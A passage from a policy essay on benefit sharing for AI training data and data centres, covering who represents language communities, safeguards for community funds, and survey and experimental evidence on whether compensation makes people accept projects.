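| Paid in by companies | 10.48 |
| Interest | 2.93 |
| Prizes for communities | −0.90 |
| Fund manager's commission | −0.69 |
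| Travel and other costs | −0.09 |
| Left in the fund | 11.72 |

Total spending was 16 per cent of what companies had paid in. The lawyers gave the same percentage for administration, so they appear to have counted the prizes as administration. Without the prizes, administration comes to about 7.5 per cent. Some of the travel money pays for representatives of Indigenous peoples and traditional communities to attend meetings, according to 2026 minutes from CGFNRB, the committee that runs the fund.

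The delay is a bigger problem than the overhead. When BNDES, the state development bank, handed the fund to Banco do Brasil in May 2025, it held more money than companies had paid in. According to the Brazilian government, the first prizes went to 20 organisations of Indigenous peoples, family farmers, traditional communities and quilombolas (descendants of people who escaped slavery). Over the next five months the fund paid no more prizes, while Banco do Brasil charged about 30,000 reais a month to manage it.

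### Defining a community for AI

A company wants one signature, and the easiest organisation to sign with is often not the whole community.

| Case | Likely signatory | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| A language spoken in several countries | A university or council in one of them | Speakers across the border |
| A diaspora | A government or institution in the home country | Emigrants whose writing is in the training data |
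| A dataset that a university built | The university | The people it recorded, and all other speakers |
| A data centre or a driverless fleet | The city that issues the permit | Neighbours outside the city, and commuters |

If a company paid Maseno University for its Dholuo recordings, speakers in Tanzania would get nothing, though some of the knowledge in the recordings is theirs too. Equal shares for each country, as in the San trust, would favour the country with fewer speakers. Shares based on the number of speakers would be fairer, but governments often don't count speakers reliably.

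A diaspora is harder to include because it may have no organisation. More than two million people of Vietnamese descent live in the United States, and some write in Vietnamese online. Many of their families fled the government that would receive the money if a fund paid countries. The Cali Fund's formula, which divides money among countries first, would create the same problem for emigrants.

The people who compile a language dataset are a different group from the people who speak the language. At Maseno, funders paid for the team's skilled work, and the 59 volunteers gave their voices and time. The millions of other Dholuo speakers did no work on the dataset, but they keep the language alive, and without them the recordings would be worth little. The NOODL licence's form for splitting proceeds covers contributors, so it would not by itself give these other speakers anything.

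The university probably holds the rights, so the whole payment would go to it unless the contract says otherwise. A reasonable division would repay any costs that grants did not cover, give the volunteers whatever the team promised them before recording, and reserve the rest for work that helps the language. The volunteers and a speakers' organisation that the university does not run should also have a say.

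Te Hiku Media is in a stronger position because the tribes that own it can hold it to account. But those tribes live in the far north, and other Māori speak other dialects. Te Hiku can license its own archive with some authority, but it cannot represent all Māori speakers.

For exposure, the usual mistake is to treat the permit boundary as the edge of the community. A data centre's noise and water use do not stop at the city limits. San Francisco can negotiate with Waymo over the airport, but a cleaner who commutes from Oakland encounters the cars every working day and cannot vote in the city. Detroit's councils at least represent a defined area around each project. A better boundary would include the people harmed, such as those who can hear the cooling fans or whose wells draw on the same groundwater. The city could still sign the contract if part of the money went to affected people outside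 its limits.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Elected trust | Leaders who answer to nobody | Elections, meetings and slow payments |
| Community protocol | A company or official choosing a friendly signatory | Long discussions before any money arrives |
| Direct payment | Officials or committees keeping the money | A register of recipients, which small sums may not justify |
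| Published accounts | Hidden delays and fees | Very little |
| Independent monitor | False or missing accounts | A salary that the company must not control |
| Ban on payments to negotiators | The company buying the other side | Poor groups may be unable to negotiate |

Accounts are the cheapest safeguard. Tripura's consist of two short tables, one of which gives election rules as the reason for a year without payments. But accounts only help if someone acts on them. Brazil's balance grew even though the public could see it, and India's national authority presented its accounts to parliament between 3 and 37 months late. A spending deadline would be more effective. For example, a fund could be required to send any money it had not spent after two years to named recipients by a fixed formula. BIOFIN recommends similar time limits and automatic transfers for India.

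A community protocol sets out in writing who may give consent and how. The San Code of Research Ethics, which Global Code of Conduct (2019) includes in a history of San institutions, is a related example. A protocol would have made it harder for officials to deal with a handpicked chief over pelargonium. The draft decision attached to IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) invites governments to help communities write protocols. It also encourages governments to report who receives the benefits, which would fill the gap in India's totals. Speakers of a small language could write a protocol now, before a company asks for recordings.

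An elected trust needs a defined group of voters. New Zealand's tribes keep registers of members, but nobody keeps a register of Dholuo speakers. Trusts also take time to set up. When the rooibos money arrived, the San trust planned to help communities build their own governing bodies before sharing the money, according to the South African Government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*.

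Direct payment suits 216 farmers who each own trees, but it makes no sense for a whole language. If a levy raised $68,000 a year for 4.5 million speakers, each would get one and a half cents. A small group, such as Maseno's 59 volunteers, could easily be paid directly.

A ban on payments to negotiators would have kept the developer's money away from the groups at Atlantic Yards, but it would also have stopped the CSIR from funding the workshops where San representatives worked out their position in the hoodia talks. A less drastic rule would let the company pay a fixed sum in advance to an independent body, which would hire the community's lawyer and pay them whether or not the talks succeeded. The rule would also ban fees that depend on an agreement being signed, since they give a lawyer a reason to accept a poor deal.

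### Is poor representation better than none?

Companies can use doubts about representation as a reason to pay nobody. The CSIR and Phytopharm asked how anyone could identify the real owners of the knowledge about hoodia, and what would happen if one group had stolen it from another. Both questions were fair, but they were also convenient for the two organisations. If the San Council had first had to consult 100,000 people in remote parts of several countries, the press might well have lost interest and the CSIR might never have signed. An AI company could raise the same doubts about who represents the speakers of almost any language. Without even a flawed council to represent it, a community will usually be paid nothing.

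The argument is much weaker when the council can give away other people's rights. The San Council promised that the San would not contest the patent or work with a competitor. This bound people in three countries, most of whom had no direct part in the deal. Wynberg worried that this exclusivity would leave the San with nothing if Pfizer withdrew. The San were later able to reach an agreement with the powder growers only because the growers' products fell outside the patent.

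An imperfect representative should therefore have limited powers. A council of Dholuo speakers in Kenya could license its recordings for five years and set aside part of the payment for Tanzanian speakers who come forward later. The council should not be able to promise that no other speaker will sue or that no other group will license its own recordings. A company would probably pay less for such a licence.

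## Does sharing benefits make people accept a project, and should it?

Even a council that represents its community has to decide what a payment is for. Companies usually offer benefits in the hope that people will stop objecting. Benefits sometimes raise support, mainly among people without firm views. In one British experiment, they raised it more when government policy required them than when developers volunteered them. Offering cash to individuals lowered support in a Swiss survey and a German experiment. In the United States, opposition to data centres grew sharply in 2026 while developers were raising their offers.

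Acceptance means that people have stopped objecting, while legitimacy means that a body with the right to decide made the decision by a fair process. A developer that sent every household a cheque might win over a town whose council had approved the project in secret, and the project would then have acceptance but little legitimacy. Another town might vote 52 to 48 for a data centre after open hearings, and nearly half the voters might still object, even though the decision was legitimate.

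Frederick County is an example of why money cannot replace a say in a project. Residents wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre zone for data centres, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it because zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums. The developer later offered $111 million, enough to pay for a school, but the money could not give residents the vote they had asked for.

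### The Swiss nuclear-waste survey

In 1993, when Switzerland was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people living near possible sites whether they would accept a repository, then asked again with a yearly payment to each resident included. According to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post on their 1997 paper, support fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent among 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent among another 206. The offers went up to $8,700 a person, and larger offers won no more support than smaller ones.

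Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty, an effect economists call crowding out. Some residents had apparently been willing to take the waste because it had to go somewhere in Switzerland, and the offer made accepting it a sale rather than a duty. But Frey and Jegen (2000) reviewed the evidence in *Motivation Crowding Theory* and found that outside incentives can also strengthen people's own motives under some conditions.

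Other explanations are possible. People may take a large payment as a sign of great danger, and those who answer the same question twice may guess what the interviewer is testing. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers. In the actual votes, the host village, Wolfenschiessen, backed the repository with compensation on offer, but voters across its canton rejected the project in 1995 and 2002.

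The Swiss effect may be smaller for AI. A country has to put its own nuclear waste somewhere, but few people feel a duty to host a data centre for Amazon, so a payment has less civic feeling to displace.

### Power lines and wind farms

*Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, by Simora, Frondel and Vance, reports a large randomised experiment in Germany in which each person answered only once. Compensation for the community did not change acceptance of a new power line, and personal compensation lowered it. The second finding supports the Swiss result on personal payments without the weakness of asking people twice.

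Studies of wind farms give more evidence that benefits increase acceptance. *Can't buy me acceptance?* asked 811 Germans to choose between invented projects near their homes that offered different benefits. Cheaper electricity, payments to the municipality and payments for social purposes all made a project more acceptable to supporters and to the large group with weak preferences. None won over the small group of opponents. The method may explain some of the difference from the power-line study, because someone comparing two wind farms will prefer the one with cheaper electricity even if talk of money has made both less appealing.

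Results from real projects are also mixed. Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool* reports on ten German case studies and finds that many people remain critical of wind farms near their homes even when the town is paid. The mayor of Hünfelden, in Hesse, said the money had helped there.

In *Community benefits or community bribes?*, the British researchers Walker, Russel and Kurz (2017) describe a 2014 experiment on support for a possible offshore wind farm. Telling people about community benefits raised their support, but adding that some people considered the benefits a bribe erased the gain.

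For their own experiment, Walker and colleagues delivered questionnaires to 1,750 homes around Torbay, a seaside area in south-west England, and received 229 usable replies. A control group read only about the wind farm. Everyone else also read that it would probably bring community benefits and that some people called these bribes. Half of the versions that mentioned benefits described them as a voluntary contribution from developers, and the other half said government policy required them.

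| What people read | Average support |
|---|---|
| Wind farm only | 4.15 |
| Wind farm with voluntary benefits | 4.31 |
| Wind farm with required benefits | 4.94 |

Only the benefits required by government policy produced a statistically significant increase in support. Support rose because people expected to gain more from the wind farm personally, not because they saw the required benefits as less of a bribe. The benefits were the same whether or not they were required, but people may have thought a developer was more likely to keep a promise that policy required.

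Some versions also quoted a developer who either admitted that people would see the benefits as bribes or denied it and spoke of being a good neighbour. Neither statement made a significant difference. The lowest average, 4.00, came from people who read about voluntary benefits and the denial, which is roughly what British developers tend to say.

The experiment was small, with about 33 people for each version, and only 13 per cent of households replied, so its finding on required benefits needs repeating elsewhere. Both British experiments found that voluntary benefits add little once people hear the word "bribe", though the same research group ran both. None of these experiments varied the timing of an offer, so they do not show whether developers should raise benefits early.

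### What would Americans accept for a data centre?

Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of Americans supported data centres in their area in November 2025 and 32 per cent opposed them. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of 3,200 adults, found 65 per cent opposed and fewer than one in five in favour by June. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* shows opposition rising from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months within a single series. This opposition may be partly specific to the United States. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* cites a global survey that found much less support there than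 in other countries.

The Virginia researchers asked everyone who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their answer. The median was $10,000, while 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. Some said no amount would persuade them. However, Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports an October poll of 2,500 registered voters in which most said they would refuse any one-time cash payment. Among those who would take the money, the median amount was again around $10,000.

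The wording may explain part of the gap. The Virginia survey asked about a rebate that a company negotiates with the local government, which may sound more respectable than cash. Opinion could also have hardened between June and October.

Actual offers are much lower than these prices. The $111 million that Frederick County refused comes to about $400 for each of its roughly 280,000 residents. The $10,000 that a developer offered each household in Hazle, Pennsylvania, would be $2,500 per person for a family of four. The Virginia researchers estimate that a $10,000 rebate for everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A company could win a bare majority for less, since people who already support the project count toward it. But survey prices may also be too low, because it is easier to accept a hypothetical payment than years of living beside cooling fans.

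The price of acceptance rises with income, from a median of $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. A company that wanted to buy acceptance as cheaply as possible would therefore build in poor places. Basing the price of risk on wages would also encourage this.

Rules may persuade people more than money does. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in which opposition fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the data centre came with AI safety rules. *Data Center National Polling* (ARI, 2026) found that 57 per cent of voters preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills, while 23 per cent preferred a halt to all new data centres. Both organisations campaign for AI regulation, and neither question mentioned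 what the rules would cost. The Rainey Center, a think tank, reports a large shift towards support after voters heard about infrastructure upgrades, community funds and local jobs. But people who have just heard a favourable message tend to say that it moved them, which does not show that they would vote for the data centre a year later.

Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within ten miles of home. People were more willing to accept a facility if they expected it to benefit their town, and they expected the least benefit from data centres. One in three people mentioned jobs when thinking about a warehouse, always favourably. Only 15 per cent did so for a data centre, and a fifth of those were sceptical. Participants also rated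 data-centre developers as the most likely to break promises. The experiment varied the type of facility, not the benefits, so it does not show that adding benefits would win people over. It does suggest that many people would doubt an offer before considering its size.

### Votes and moratoria

The Federation's list, which is not exhaustive, has 42 local measures on data centres in 24 states. Of these, 33 date from 2026, including one ballot that was only scheduled. Fourteen of the 42 are moratoria, which pause new projects for a few months to over a year. In June, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent ban, the first that American voters had passed. In Port Washington, a requirement for a public vote on tax incentives passed with 66 per cent of the vote. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide pause on permits.

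Companies have also cancelled projects. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, counted at least 88 cancellations since 2021 and more than 50 counties with bans, nearly all short-term. In their March survey of 2,187 people, 52 per cent supported a national, state or county ban. About 10 per cent supported both a ban and a data centre in their own county, so some people had not thought the question through.

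None of this shows whether benefit offers increase acceptance. Companies probably offer more where they expect opposition, so generous offers and fierce opposition would appear together even if every offer helped a little. Deals that satisfy residents often lead to no vote or news coverage, so successes are easily missed. Voters in Monterey Park decided whether to ban data centres, not whether to accept a particular benefit package. Local governments that adopt a moratorium nearly always say that their zoning code does not cover data centres and that they need time to write rules, which would be true with or without an offer.

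The votes also reflect attitudes to AI as a whole. UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people who assess a proposed data centre are judging the entire industry, which no town can negotiate over. A good test of whether benefits increase acceptance would compare similar proposals with and without them and record when each offer was made. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) notes that even basic community reactions are hard to study for lack of centralised data.

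In a post on 21 October 2026, President Trump urged companies to pay communities a "dividend" and said that unpopular data centres "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", according to TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026). Heatmap suggests that Republican losses in the midterm elections count against the idea, but the elections came 13 days after the post, almost nobody had received a dividend, and voters had many other concerns.

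### Is it a bribe?

Residents in Hazle compared the $10,000 offer to a bribe. Opponents of projects make this accusation so consistently that Breakey et al. (2025) devote a paper to it. *Community benefit or bribe* (pv magazine Australia, 2025) defines a bribe as a benefit meant to make someone violate the duties of a role. A police officer who takes money to ignore an offence does this, but a resident has no duty to oppose a data centre and may decide that a quieter fan and a new school are enough. By this definition, most community payments aren't bribes, but a payment to a council member or a state agency's staff could be.

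The definition does not settle every case. Jim Gifford, then leader of Aberdeenshire Council in Scotland, objected to wind developers who promised a fund only if local people supported their application. "In any language that's not a contribution, that's a bribe," he told Energy Voice. Planning consultations are supposed to collect residents' honest views, and a payment that depends on their answers corrupts the process. A payment that depends only on the project going ahead is less troubling because objectors receive it too. Hazle's offer was of this kind, according to Hoplamazian, but it still gave every household a reason to want the project approved.

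Another reply is that the money is owed for the burden, whatever people think of the project. Cowell, Bristow and Munday (2012), in *Wind energy and justice for disadvantaged communities*, argue that benefits redress the effects of wind farms on people nearby and are not simply a way to speed up planning consent. On this view, a fund that changed nobody's mind could still succeed, and a company could not justify cutting the payment because a town remained hostile. Redress is a better justification for benefit sharing than acceptance, but few companies would volunteer money on these terms, so it mostly supports compulsory payment.

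### What payments do to neighbours, critics and lawmakers

Benefits can give a community more than money. The rooibos agreement acknowledged San and Khoi knowledge that tea companies had used for generations without paying. A fund can also pay for a lawyer or a noise engineer, which makes the next negotiation less unequal. Walker and colleagues note that local people in Denmark and Germany have often owned shares in wind farms, and an owner can expect to see the accounts.

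But payments also divide people. If every household in a township receives $10,000, a family just across the boundary may hear the same fans and get nothing. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, teachers received $50,000 bonuses from Meta, according to Hoplamazian. A shop assistant whose water bill rose would have reason to resent that, and a teacher worried about her own bill might hesitate to say so.

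Some agreements restrict criticism. The Los Angeles coalition promised to speak for the arena district at public hearings. In 2010 The New York Times reported that a wind-farm developer in Oregon had offered neighbours $5,000 to sign a waiver promising not to complain about excessive noise. Settling a possible lawsuit is normal, but a promise not to complain also deprives regulators and other towns of information. In an AI agreement, such a clause could stop a language group from reporting that a speech recogniser had begun to misspell its dialect, as one version of Te Hiku's recogniser did. Agreements should state that recipients may still criticise the company and testify.

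Deals can also take the place of rules. Frederick County's rejected agreement would have frozen the site's zoning for years. Both chambers of Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a data centre in the town of Jay, which had already approved the project on the site of a closed mill. One town's hopes for a single site therefore helped block a statewide pause. Mills could answer that the state was respecting the town's own decision.

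A fund that depends on AI revenue raises the same problem on a larger scale, because its recipients lose money whenever a restriction slows sales. American states have this conflict of interest with tobacco, because under a 1998 settlement cigarette makers pay them yearly sums that vary with sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from dozens of states then asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. A culture ministry funded by a levy on AI revenue would have a similar reason to oppose a rule that delayed a new model.

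Governments sometimes restrict industries they depend on for revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, hosts more than 25 million square feet of data centres and relies heavily on their taxes, yet it tightened its zoning rules for them in 2025. The form of payment also affects how dependent recipients become. A fixed sum, like Lancaster's, gives them no stake in the company's sales. Alaska's Permanent Fund, the model for the proposed data-centre dividend, invests the state's oil royalties and pays residents from the returns, so a bad year for oil does not immediately reduce their payments. A language fund could likewise invest a levy and spend only the income, though it would have little to spend in its first years.

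### Consent before money, or money for consent

If a community decides on a project before anyone mentions money, people can judge the noise, water use or surveillance separately from the payment, and they can refuse without giving up a new school. The FDA asks ethics committees to assess medical trials the same way. Consent given first is also easier to interpret. When a town accepts a data centre and $45 million together, nobody can tell whether residents thought the building was safe or merely needed the money.

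The disadvantage is that a community loses its leverage once it consents. The Los Angeles unions lost theirs by supporting the arena before they had a written promise on wages. Cameroon avoids this under the Nagoya Protocol by issuing the permit only after both consent and a contract, so a village that dislikes the terms can still stop the project. A town could vote on whether it wants a data centre and on limits for water and noise, then withhold the final permit until the developer signs a benefits agreement. The limits would have to be excluded from the benefits negotiation, or officials could trade them for money.

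A law could also fix the payment before any company applies. Everyone then knows the amount, objectors receive their share, and no developer can raise its offer the week before a vote. The Torbay experiment suggests people have more confidence in such benefits. A standard payment still gives a town a reason to say yes, as ordinary property tax does. It may also be too low for a village with unusually heavy burdens. In the United States, a fee attached to a building permit would also have to satisfy *Sheetz*.

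Companies have mostly copied training data first and discussed payment later, much as the CSIR patented hoodia's compounds before it spoke to the San. Payment at that stage can settle a debt, but it cannot obtain consent, because the decision has already been made. A language community that accepts money for recordings already in a model should not have to declare that it approved of the copying.
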